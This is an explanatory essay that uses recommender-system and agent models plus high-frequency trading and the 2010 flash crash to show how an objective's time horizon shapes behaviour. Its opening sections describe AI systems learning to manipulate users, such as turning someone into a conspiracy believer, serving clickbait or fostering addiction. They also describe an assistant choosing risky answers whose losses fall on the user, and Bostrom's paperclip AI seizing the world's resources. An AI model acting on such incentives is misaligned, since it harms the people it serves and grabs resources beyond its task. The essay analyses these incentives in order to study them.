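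Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons remove incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by identifying three ways the horizon matters. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system cannot learn a ten-step manipulation in five-step episodes. It can make influence more worthwhile, because the system has more time to make up for any reward it gives up at first. It can also reveal harm that a short horizon hides, because the person's later dissatisfaction starts to count.

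They illustrate the effect of an initial loss with the example of Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Leaving him alone earns 10 per step. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the short horizon protects him. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

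A theorem extends this to a whole class of cases. It applies when a person has two possible states of mind, the system's actions have predictable results, and one particular action moves the person permanently from the first state to the second. If the system's best long-run average reward per step is higher with the change than without it, then for every sufficiently long horizon all the best policies bring the change about. Any loss of reward from changing the person happens once, while the gain recurs at every step and eventually exceeds the loss. Bob can change back, so the theorem does not strictly cover him, but the arithmetic works in the same way. This supports the view that long horizons are dangerous, but it doesn't imply that short ones are safe.

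The paper's clickbait example shows how a short horizon can fail. A recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher immediate reward but disillusions the user, which lowers later rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that news earns 5 points and clickbait 8 from a trusting user, that news earns 1 and clickbait 0 from a disillusioned user, and that trust never returns.

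A recommender that plans one step ahead shows clickbait, because clickbait earns 8 points and news earns 5. Each later item then earns 1 point, so ten items earn 17. A recommender that plans two steps ahead shows news, because news followed by clickbait earns 13 points and clickbait followed by news earns 9. It plans again before each item, makes the same choice, and earns 50 points over ten items. The best policies in the paper follow this pattern, showing a trusting user clickbait at a planning depth of one and news at any greater depth, so only the system with the shortest possible horizon has an incentive to change the user.

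If the system knows that exactly ten items remain, the best sequence is nine items of news followed by one of clickbait, for a total of 53. The objective gives no weight to any harm from the last item, because that harm falls after the deadline. A platform that divided its users' time into many short sessions and optimised each one separately would have this incentive at the end of every session.

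An intermediate horizon can be worse than either a shorter or a longer one. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Over five steps, influence earns 4 and doing nothing earns 5. Over six steps, influence earns 10 and doing nothing earns 6. Influence remains the better choice up to fifteen steps, and from sixteen steps doing nothing is better again. Cutting the horizon from twenty steps to ten to make the system safer would therefore create an incentive to seek influence.

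Changing the horizon can also replace one kind of influence with another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the longer horizon lets it learn to make users addicted.

These small constructed cases prove that a shorter horizon can increase an incentive to influence people, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues say that the influence incentives of long horizons may be the most worrying. Their definition also depends on what they count as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, they treat showing news as the default and acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

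A short horizon can lead to recklessness as well as manipulation. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards and who must stop when it reaches zero. Such an agent never bears a loss larger than its remaining budget, much as the shareholders of a bankrupt company lose only what they invested.

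In one example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation when it runs out. The assistant has a budget of 10, one round left, and three possible answers.

| Answer | Possible rewards | True expected reward | Expected reward with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
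| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant chooses the extreme one because it counts only 10 of the possible loss of 100. The other 90 falls on someone else after the conversation has ended. Making the loss larger doesn't help, because the assistant would still count only 10 even if the total were 1,000.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with small enough budgets behave this way as the deadline approaches. When many rounds remain, an agent with a small budget tends to avoid risk, because if it runs out it loses everything it could have earned later. In one of their numerical examples, the agent stopped choosing the risky action when the horizon grew from 100 to 200 steps.

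The short horizon does not cause this by itself. With a large enough budget, the agent bears the full loss and picks the action with the best true average. With the table's figures, this happens in the last round once the budget passes 50. The analysis assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows every probability and has only one kind of budget, so it shows an incentive but does not predict what any real assistant will do. Still, it counts against the idea that a system with little time left has little reason to do anything drastic.

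### Limiting a goal's scale as well as its time

A system can also do far too much in pursuit of a modest goal. This concern goes back to a thought experiment in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a very capable AI has the goal of making at least a million paperclips. Even after reaching a million, the AI can never be completely certain that it has, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be faulty. Making more paperclips slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded, so it goes on making them. If the goal is exactly a million, the AI can instead keep recounting them and turning more of the world into machinery for checking.

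If the chance of a miscount is 1 per cent and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first recount raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. An agent that cares only about the probability of success has a reason to recount at every stage, because recounting uses up nothing it values.

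A deadline helps, but less than it might seem. If the objective is to have a million paperclips by six o'clock, the AI has no reason to count them after six. Until then, it still has a reason to use every camera, computer and assistant it can get, and a more capable AI can get more of them in an hour. How much of the world it takes over depends on how fast it can act, so a shorter deadline helps only to the extent that it leaves the AI too little time to take all the resources it could use.

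Another possible remedy is to ask for less certainty. The designers could tell the AI to stop looking for plans once it has one with a 99 per cent chance of success. Bostrom objects that this permits a modest plan but doesn't require one. A plan to cover the continent with paperclip factories also meets the 99 per cent threshold, and the AI may think of it first.

Penalizing effort works better in the example. If each recount carries a penalty equal to losing 0.01 percentage points of probability, the AI makes two recounts and stops, since the third would gain less than the penalty. This limits the goal's scale directly, and would do so even without a deadline. But the penalty is hard to set. If it covers only the AI's own electricity and leaves out the burden on people whose computers it borrows, the AI will borrow a great many computers because doing so adds little to the penalty.

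## High-frequency trading and what a millisecond objective depends on

A stock exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Each entry is a limit order, which sets the highest price its owner will pay or the lowest they will accept. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $600.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $600.02. A trader who wants to buy immediately pays $600.02, one who wants to sell immediately gets $600.00, and the two-cent difference is the spread. The exchange processes incoming messages one at a time, and if several orders name the same price, it fills the oldest first.

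A market maker keeps offers to buy and sell in the order book and earns the spread between them, for example by repeatedly buying at $600.00 and selling at $600.02. High-frequency firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s, according to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). The main danger for a market maker is that the share's value changes while the market maker's offers are still in the book. If the share is suddenly worth ten cents more, an offer to sell at $600.02 is stale, and whoever accepts it first profits at the market maker's expense.

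Arbitrage means buying something in one place and selling it, or something nearly equivalent, for more in another. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, study latency arbitrage, in which opportunities are so mechanical and obvious that capturing them is mainly a contest of speed. The same American share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a large enough price change on one makes quotes stale on all the others. Similar races occur between options and shares, between government bonds and futures, and between currencies.

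### From Chicago to New Jersey

The best-studied example involves two ways of betting on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is the E-mini, a futures contract that trades on computers in Aurora, near Chicago. The other is SPY, a fund designed to track the index, which trades on several exchanges in New Jersey. Price changes usually appear in the futures first. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2014), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, put the distance from Aurora to Nasdaq's computers in Carteret, New Jersey, at 1,187 kilometres, which light covers in just under four milliseconds.

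Suppose a burst of buying in Aurora raises the futures price enough to increase the value of one share of the fund from $600.01 to $600.11. A market maker in Carteret is still offering 5,000 shares at $600.02. For almost four milliseconds, nobody in New Jersey can know that this offer is too cheap. A rival firm gets the news by microwave radio after about 4.5 milliseconds and sends an order to buy all 5,000 shares. The market maker gets the news by optical fibre after about 6.65 milliseconds and tries to cancel the offer, but the shares have already been sold. The rival has gained about nine cents a share, or $450, because its information arrived two milliseconds sooner.

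A one-millisecond trade in Carteret therefore depends on earlier events in Aurora but not on new ones.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how closely the two prices move together over intervals of different lengths. The prices move almost identically over longer intervals, but their correlation breaks down completely at one millisecond, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's summary of the paper.

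A simple model shows why. Suppose the fund copies every move of the futures exactly, but L milliseconds late, and each move is independent of the ones before it. If you record both price changes over the same window of T milliseconds, the fund's window contains moves that the futures made L milliseconds earlier. The two windows therefore have T − L milliseconds of moves in common, and the correlation is

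1 − L/T,

or zero if T is shorter than L. With a delay of 7 milliseconds, the correlation is 0 over one millisecond, 0.3 over ten, 0.93 over a hundred, and more than 0.999 over a minute. Real prices are noisier, but the model explains how two instruments can be one market to a pension fund and two separate markets to a fast enough program.

This supports the confinement view, but how long the two markets stay separate depends on the links between them. Budish and colleagues found that the median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A program with a 50-millisecond horizon would typically have finished before the fund's price caught up in 2005, but long after it caught up in 2011, because the links between the markets had changed. Faster traders shortened the opportunities, but their profitability stayed constant.

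### What the speed race cost

Laughlin and colleagues measured how quickly price news travelled from Chicago to New Jersey, using trading records from 558 days between April 2010 and August 2012. Each time the futures price changed, they counted the shares that traders added to or withdrew from the fund's order book in Carteret, at prices near the last trade, over the 30 milliseconds before and after. The delay before the order book responded shows how long the news took to arrive.

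In April 2010 the response took 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds. That August, Spread Networks opened a shorter fibre route, reportedly for about $300 million, which cut the delay to about 6.65 milliseconds. From March 2011 the delay fell by roughly two more milliseconds. The researchers attribute this partly to microwave networks, which are faster because light travels faster through air than through glass. They found licences for at least 15 such networks and estimated that about 20 firms were spending $8 million each to build one. They expected the best to reach about 4.03 milliseconds, a tenth of a millisecond above the physical minimum.

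They also found that the fund sometimes responded sooner than light could have carried the news. Their two explanations are that some programs had learned to predict the futures price, and that some firms timed orders to arrive in both places together. A program in New Jersey that predicts the Chicago price depends on whatever made that price predictable, even before a signal from the latest price change reaches it.

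*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* compares the speed race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Every firm has to pay for speed to avoid losing to the others, and investors bear the cost through wider spreads.

### Races at a single exchange

Ordinary market data omit the losers of a race because failed orders leave no trace in the order book. Aquilina and colleagues therefore obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They counted an event as a race if at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel quotes at the same stale price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

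They define "the same time" by causal reach: the second order belongs to the race only if it came too soon after the first to be a response to it. That window is the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), plus 29 microseconds for the fastest reaction they observed. They capped it at 500 microseconds because by then the second trader might have seen fresh news from another exchange. Competitors in a race are therefore reacting to a common earlier cause rather than to each other.

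On average, each of the 100 largest shares had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have produced fewer than four near-coincidences a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and about 4 per cent of the time the later message won because of how the exchange's systems processed the messages. The races took up 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day and accounted for about 22 per cent of its trading volume. Six firms won more than 80 per cent of the races.

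An average race was worth only about £2, but there were about 71,000 a day across the 350 shares, worth roughly £130,000 a day on one exchange. The researchers estimate that races are worth $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks in one country. Races add about 50 pence to the cost of a £10,000 trade, and the researchers calculate that removing this cost, for instance by collecting orders into batches, would make trading 17 per cent cheaper by their measure.

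They also measured how long the winner has to wait for its profit. At first the winner usually shows a loss, because it has paid the seller's price and the market has barely moved. This is how the average profit on the 100 largest shares grew, in hundredths of a per cent of the price:

| Time after the race | Average profit |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.31 |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.68 |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.83 |
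| 1 second | 1.01 |
| 10 seconds | 1.20 |
| 100 seconds | 1.25 |

The race ends within microseconds, but a firm that measured its results after one millisecond would record only a quarter of what the race was worth ten seconds later. About a fifth of races showed a loss after one second. Many "millisecond" strategies therefore combine a very short planning horizon with an objective horizon of seconds. In ten seconds, a signal in fibre can make 50 round trips to the other side of the planet.

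### How short the reaction times have become

*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) finds that the next order often arrives about 29 microseconds after an exchange's order book changes. It attributes nearly all of this delay to the round trip through the exchange, because the trading programs need only a few microseconds to decide.

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examines more than a year of data on futures tied to the Nasdaq-100 index. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart but published the results in packets at least 7.5 microseconds apart. Maciejewski's software needed about one microsecond to update its copy of the order book. He is one practitioner describing one exchange, and he leaves open why orders arrive so close together, so his figures show how fast a program can react but not how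 often programs race.

Light travels a little over two kilometres in 7.5 microseconds, so the only new events that could affect a program with that horizon are those in the exchange's building or neighbouring ones. In practice, a horizon can't confine an objective much more tightly than this.

Cryptocurrency traders are now going through the same change. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examined a kind of arbitrage carried out as a sequence of trades. For one common type on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, the most common gap between the first and second trades was originally 70 to 80 milliseconds. In recent months, almost all the gaps were under 10 milliseconds. The paper suggests that competition is the cause, since each opportunity goes to whoever arrives first, and profits per sequence were falling.

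### Where to stand between two exchanges

When a security trades in two distant cities, a trader near one exchange sees its prices early and the other's late. Wissner-Gross and Freer asked where a trader should be located to profit from gaps between the two prices. They assume that each price drifts away from its normal level and then returns to it at a steady rate. A trader between the cities sees a gap and sends one order to each city, but part of the gap disappears before the orders arrive.

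If the price swings are fast, and roughly equal and opposite in the two cities, the best place is a weighted average of the two locations. Its distance from city X is

D × a_Y / (a_X + a_Y),

where D is the distance between the cities, and a_X and a_Y are the rates at which their prices return to normal. If the cities are 3,000 kilometres apart and Y's prices return twice as fast as X's, the trader should be 2,000 kilometres from X and 1,000 from Y. It pays to be closer to the city where the opportunity fades sooner.

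Two cooperating programs, one in each city, could imitate the trader in the middle. But each exchange would see one program building up a large one-sided position and would demand collateral against the risk. Wissner-Gross and Freer argue that the trader in the middle could prove to both exchanges that it had just sent the offsetting order.

"Relativistic Statistical Arbitrage" maps the best locations for coordinating trades between each of the 1,326 pairs of 52 major exchanges, and many of them are in the ocean. The map is only illustrative, because it relies on a guess about how fast prices return to normal, based on how often shares change hands on each exchange. A program halfway between London and New York would be about 2,800 kilometres from each. At the speed of light, prices would take 9 milliseconds to reach it, and its orders would take another 9 milliseconds to arrive. A trade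 that depended on two continents would therefore fit within a horizon of under 20 milliseconds.

The distance between exchanges can also make the current price unclear. American rules refer to a national best price, which combines quotes from exchanges many kilometres apart. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) argues that distant quotes have no single order in time, so firms that see them sooner can exploit the national best price. In 2015 and 2016 the official combined feed was about 1.1 milliseconds behind, while subscribers to the exchanges' own feeds received data within tens of microseconds. The official feed has since become faster.

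In Wissner-Gross and Freer's line of exchanges, fast price swings fade before they reach the next exchange, which supports the confinement view. How fast a swing must be to fade depends on how quickly traders close a price gap between exchanges. A swing that repeats more often than about once every nine half-lives of the gap shrinks to roughly a third of its size or less within one step. Wissner-Gross and Freer cite half-lives of one to five days for shares listed in two countries, which would stop any swing shorter than nine days. If traders closed half of a gap in ten milliseconds, swings lasting several seconds would pass easily from one exchange to the next.

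This is a mathematical result about an idealised line, and it was not tested against market data. In the simpler case of two exchanges with nobody trading in between, prices in the model travel at full speed, and the microwave route from Chicago to New Jersey is much closer to that case. Firms competing on speed profit from building direct links, which undo the damping. The damping could still matter among markets that fast traders have not found worth connecting.

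### True and false news

At 2 p.m. on 18 September 2013, the U.S. Federal Reserve announced that it would not yet reduce its support for the economy. Some trading firms had received the announcement earlier, on condition that they not act on it before 2 p.m. Laughlin and colleagues report that $4.9 million of SPY changed hands in New Jersey at a single instant, 0.39 milliseconds after the hour, and that a large number of E-mini contracts traded in Chicago within about a millisecond of the hour. Light takes almost four milliseconds to travel between the two markets, so traders in each market must have been reacting to the Fed's decision, which had reached them in advance, rather than to trades in the other market.

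False news can have the same reach. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted at 1:07 p.m. New York time that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes the S&P 500 fell by almost 1 per cent, which cut the value of its companies by around $136 billion. The AP and the White House denied the story, and prices were back near their earlier level by about 1:13 p.m.

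The second case lasted longer and moved prices much further. On the morning of 7 April 2025, American shares were falling for a third trading day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Shortly after 10:10 a.m., posts on X claimed that his adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had been asked about a pause in a television interview that morning but had not said this. The business channel CNBC repeated the headline on air, and the news agency Reuters passed it on.

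The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7 per cent that morning, and within minutes it was up as much as 3.4 per cent. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain disappeared within about half an hour of the first posts. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose 9.5 per cent.

At 1:08 p.m. on the day of the hack, the result of a program trading SPY with a one-second horizon depended on who had the password to a news agency's account. The short horizon made this dependence worse, because a longer one would have averaged out the error. Someone who bought at 1:08 and sold a second later probably lost money because of a false story, while someone who bought at 1:06 and sold at 1:16 ended roughly where they started, because the price had recovered.

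Neither episode shows how much of the move came from high-frequency traders. People can read a headline and trade on it within minutes, and many probably did, especially in 2025, when investors were already waiting for tariff news. The episodes do show that a claim about the world, true or false, can change a price within minutes. Every objective that depends on the price then depends on the claim.

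### Whether a program needs to know about the world

A trading program can depend on the White House even though nothing in it represents the White House. It might read a few prices and the sizes of the offers in one order book. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about people. If tin becomes scarce, those who use it need only see that the price has risen to use less, whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

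Laughlin and colleagues provide some evidence that such a program might need little information. They estimate that trades responding directly to Chicago futures made up 20 per cent of all trading in SPY. They counted about 10,000 such trades a day and calculated that these would need only about 20,000 bits of information, or roughly one bit a second, similar to Thomas Edison's stock ticker. The programs actually read more than this, because they also need to know the state of the local order book, and the London data contained about 150,000 messages per share per day. But nearly all of this information describes one market, and none of it requires a model of politics or mining.

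The reply is correct that the program needs to know only prices. This is reassuring for anyone worried about systems that scheme, because such a program cannot plan to influence a president or hack a news agency. But its result still depends on what happens at the White House, just as Hayek's tin buyers depended on what happened at the mine.

A narrow signal can also make the dependence harder to manage. The price alone does not show whether a fall came from a real explosion, a hacked account or a large sale by a fund that needed cash, and the best response may differ in each case. A person who saw the 2013 post could check whether other news agencies were reporting the explosions, but a program that read only prices could not. Its designers could have tested it on years of past prices that included no fall caused by a hacked news account.

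## How the 2010 flash crash spread across markets in minutes

In the largest sale of the 2010 flash crash, Waddell & Reed, a Kansas mutual fund company, used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. Fifteen minutes after the program started, shares in companies unrelated to the order were trading for a penny. The day is therefore a good test of how far the effects of a narrow objective can spread.

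The buyer and seller of an E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract, agree on a price now and settle the difference in cash on a fixed date, at $50 per index point. With the index near 1,100, one contract represented about $55,000 of shares, and Waddell & Reed's whole order about $4.1 billion. The firm owned many shares and wanted to protect itself against a fall by selling futures, which gain value for the seller when the index drops. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order "large but basically unremarkable". That slightly understates how unusual it was, since only two single-day sales in the previous year had been as large, one of them by the same firm.

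The American regulators of futures and share trading, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. Their staffs published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) almost five months later. Most of the times and quantities below come from the report's summary, as reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). All times are New York time.

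### From 2:32 to 2:45

The market was already weak. Investors were worried about Greek government debt, the euro had begun to fall sharply at about 1 p.m., and by 2:30 the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 per cent. There were also fewer buyers than usual. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, reports that buy orders across all prices fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to less than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

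At 2:32 the program began selling. Each minute it aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long the sale took. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries probably bought the first batches, and the high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Longer-term investors also bought some, and arbitrageurs bought the rest while selling the same value of SPY, the fund that tracks the index, or of the individual shares.

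High-frequency traders rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon wanted to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they cut their holdings by about 2,000 contracts while trading nearly 140,000, a third of all trading. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes. SPY fell by about the same amount because arbitrageurs were buying futures and selling SPY.

By then the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those seconds. Offers to buy had shrunk to about 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. According to testimony from CME Group, which runs the exchange, sales of 1,100 contracts in the last half-second pushed the price down 12.75 points, and the gap between the best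 offers to buy and to sell, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds because the next trades would have set off a run of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could happen until an auction set a new price. More buyers arrived, the market reopened at about 1,056.50, and the E-mini then rose by more than 40 points.

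Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, while prices were rising. It did well by its own measure, because it sold at roughly the speed its owners had asked for.

### Why faster trading made the seller sell faster

Tying a sale to trading volume normally makes sense because a busy market usually has more willing buyers, so a large seller can sell more without moving the price much. But volume also includes trades in which intermediaries pass the same contract back and forth.

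Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells S contracts, total volume is 10,000 + mS. In the next minute the program sells 9 per cent of that total. Starting from a minute with 10,000 trades, its sales look like this:

| Minute | Each contract trades once | Each trades 6 times | Each trades 12 times |
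|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,055 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,957 | no limit |

If nobody resells, the program's own trades barely affect its speed. At six trades per contract, its speed roughly doubles. The loop keeps growing instead of settling once 0.09 × m reaches 1, at about 11 trades per contract. Above that, each contract sold leads the program to sell more than one further contract in the next minute.

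The volume figures fit a loop of this kind but do not prove one. CME Group counted 73,880 contracts traded in the five minutes from 2:30 and 276,094 in the five minutes from 2:45. Nine per cent of those volumes is about 1,300 contracts a minute in the first period and 5,000 in the second. At the first rate, the sale would have taken almost an hour instead of about 20 minutes. But much of the extra volume came from frightened sellers and arbitrageurs, and nobody has published a figure for m. It therefore isn't clear how much of the acceleration the program itself caused.

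The last time Waddell & Reed had sold at least this many contracts in a day, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The comparison is rough because the market was probably calmer then, but the seller and the size of the order were much the same. The large difference in the instructions was that the May program ignored price and time. Officials did not explain why the firm sold so quickly in May, except to suggest that it was already late in the trading day.

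### Why shares kept falling after the futures recovered

The trouble in individual shares continued after the E-mini recovered, and most of it came after 2:45. Berman says that traders told the SEC staff in long interviews that they had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast to trust. The staff had expected to find that technical problems at the exchanges were to blame.

Many firms' programs stop automatically when prices move beyond set limits, so that staff can check what is happening. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, whether their firm had reached its limits on losses, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered to buy fewer shares or left the market altogether. Some traded by hand, but volume was nearly ten times its usual level and they could follow only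 a few stocks.

Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving, including stop orders from ordinary investors. For some shares, the only remaining bids were stub quotes, which were placeholders that nobody expected to use. A market maker that had to quote prices at all times but did not want to trade could meet the requirement by offering to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. Orders to sell immediately at the best available price were matched with whatever bids remained, so some shares sold for a cent.

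More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. In a preliminary count, the SEC (2010) found 11,510 trades at prices 90 per cent or more below earlier levels. About 3.6 million shares changed hands in those trades for roughly $560,000, or about 16 cents each.

There were few buyers even for shares in the largest companies. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next. Berman calculates that about $25 million of buying at the first price would have met the selling in that minute, but nobody provided it. The share then rose more than 25 per cent in five minutes. Anyone with a one-day horizon and some confidence in the data could have made a great deal of money. But the firms watching closely enough to act that quickly mostly had short horizons and strict limits on losses, and most long-term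 investors were not watching minute by minute. Short horizons were therefore part of the reason the fall went so far.

### What different explanations blame

Total volume is the wrong comparison for Waddell & Reed's sale, which its defenders point out was only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day. High-frequency traders added a great deal to volume, but their purchases and sales nearly cancelled out, so they provided almost no lasting demand for contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while longer-term buyers bought about 50,000 more than they sold. Without the 35,000 contracts Waddell & Reed sold in that period, the sellers' figure would have been about 45,000, which the buyers could have absorbed. Other people would have behaved differently without the order, so this comparison isn't conclusive,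 but it suggests that the order mattered much more than its share of volume implies.

One objection to blaming the sale for the crash is that more than half of it took place after the price began to recover. Berman's answer is that the order affected other traders' behaviour after a delay of a few minutes. The data company Nanex objected that the seller only waited for buyers and never accepted the best price on offer, in which case it did not push the price down directly. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the sale, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

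Many people blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, tested whether these traders had changed their behaviour, using records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They used only the three earlier days to identify accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They then measured how each second's change in these traders' holdings related to price changes in that second and the previous 20.

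The relationship did not change significantly while prices were falling. The same 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, on 6 May or on the earlier days. Slower intermediaries changed their pattern, and some left the market. The study also found that high-frequency traders usually traded ahead of price changes. They made 34 per cent of all purchases that accepted the best offer to sell, but 58 per cent of those in the last 100 contracts before the price rose.

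This partly clears the high-frequency traders, because no program needed to malfunction for the crash to happen. But behaviour that is harmless in a balanced market can do harm when sellers outnumber buyers. A limit of 4,000 contracts matters little if the two sides are about equal. On 6 May sellers outnumbered buyers by about 30,000 contracts, and the high-frequency traders, having reached their limit, sold 2,000 contracts into a falling market. In shares, their behaviour did change. Berman found that 17 firms, which he said "did ride that wave down", moved from roughly balanced trading to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45, about in line with the rest of the market.

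Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, blame a failure of arbitrage. Arbitrage carried the fall from futures to shares, but they argue that the crash was worse because this link broke down. While arbitrageurs are working, someone selling futures near Chicago can in effect reach buyers of shares in New Jersey, so the two markets share the selling. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the local buyers left, and the price can collapse. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and they show that such a breakdown can be very expensive for the seller.

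The two accounts can both be right about different minutes. Arbitrage spread the fall to other markets between 2:41 and 2:45, and probably made it shallower in the futures market until the arbitrage began to fail. Losing that link between markets may then have deepened the crash. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, similarly found that prices of shares and funds moved to greater extremes if their trading was split across many venues.

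David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) looked for warning signs in the balance of orders. Order flow is toxic for a market maker when its trading partners know something it doesn't, so that it keeps buying just before prices fall. Their measure of this toxicity averages the estimated imbalance between purchases and sales over recent blocks of equal trading volume. For example, a block of 50,000 contracts with 10,000 purchases and 40,000 sales has an imbalance of 30,000/50,000, or 0.6. The measure was abnormally high in the hours before the crash, which would explain why market makers were leaving. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later disputed this, finding that the measure peaked after the crash and rose largely because trading was heavy. Market makers had certainly been withdrawing all day, but it is much less clear that the measure gave a useful warning.

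The last explanation led to a prosecution. In 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to prosecutors, on 6 May 2010 his program kept sell orders worth roughly $170–200 million a few price steps above the market, at times more than a quarter of all the sell orders in the book. Other traders would see heavy selling, prices would slip, and he could profit. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

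Sarao's guilt doesn't prove that he caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days when no crash occurred, and his program stopped at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Some economists who reexamined the trading records think his orders were highly unlikely to have been the cause. He may still have helped drive buyers out of the market earlier in the afternoon. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner five years before the charges, concluded that there was "no one culprit" and that the links between markets had made matters worse.

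### Later crashes

Similar events have occurred in markets with different rules and products. The figures for the first three come from official investigations by five American agencies, a committee of the Bank for International Settlements and two British regulators. The last is the most recent large case, and academic researchers have also studied it.

| Event | Depth | Duration | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
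| US government bonds, 15 October 2014 | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points and rebounded | 12 minutes | Bonds and bond futures |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | About 9% against the dollar | Most of the fall reversed within about ten minutes | Mainly one currency, in direct trading and in futures |
| European shares, 2 May 2022 | Sweden's main index fell by nearly 8% | Minutes | Share indices in several countries |
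| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | Bitcoin fell about 14% from the day's high, some smaller coins by more than half | Steepest falls within about an hour, with only partial recovery by the next day | Exchanges worldwide |

The 2022 crash is the most similar to the 2010 one. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and by mistake set up a sale of $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but $189 billion went to a program that would sell the shares in pieces over the rest of the day. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, somewhat less than Waddell & Reed had sold by 2:45 in 2010. It was a public holiday in Britain, so fewer people than usual were trading.

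Investigators found no single cause for the 2014 case, although they noted that high-speed firms did most of the trading and that banks had reduced the amount they were willing to trade. In each of the first three cases, prices moved a long way before people could find out why.

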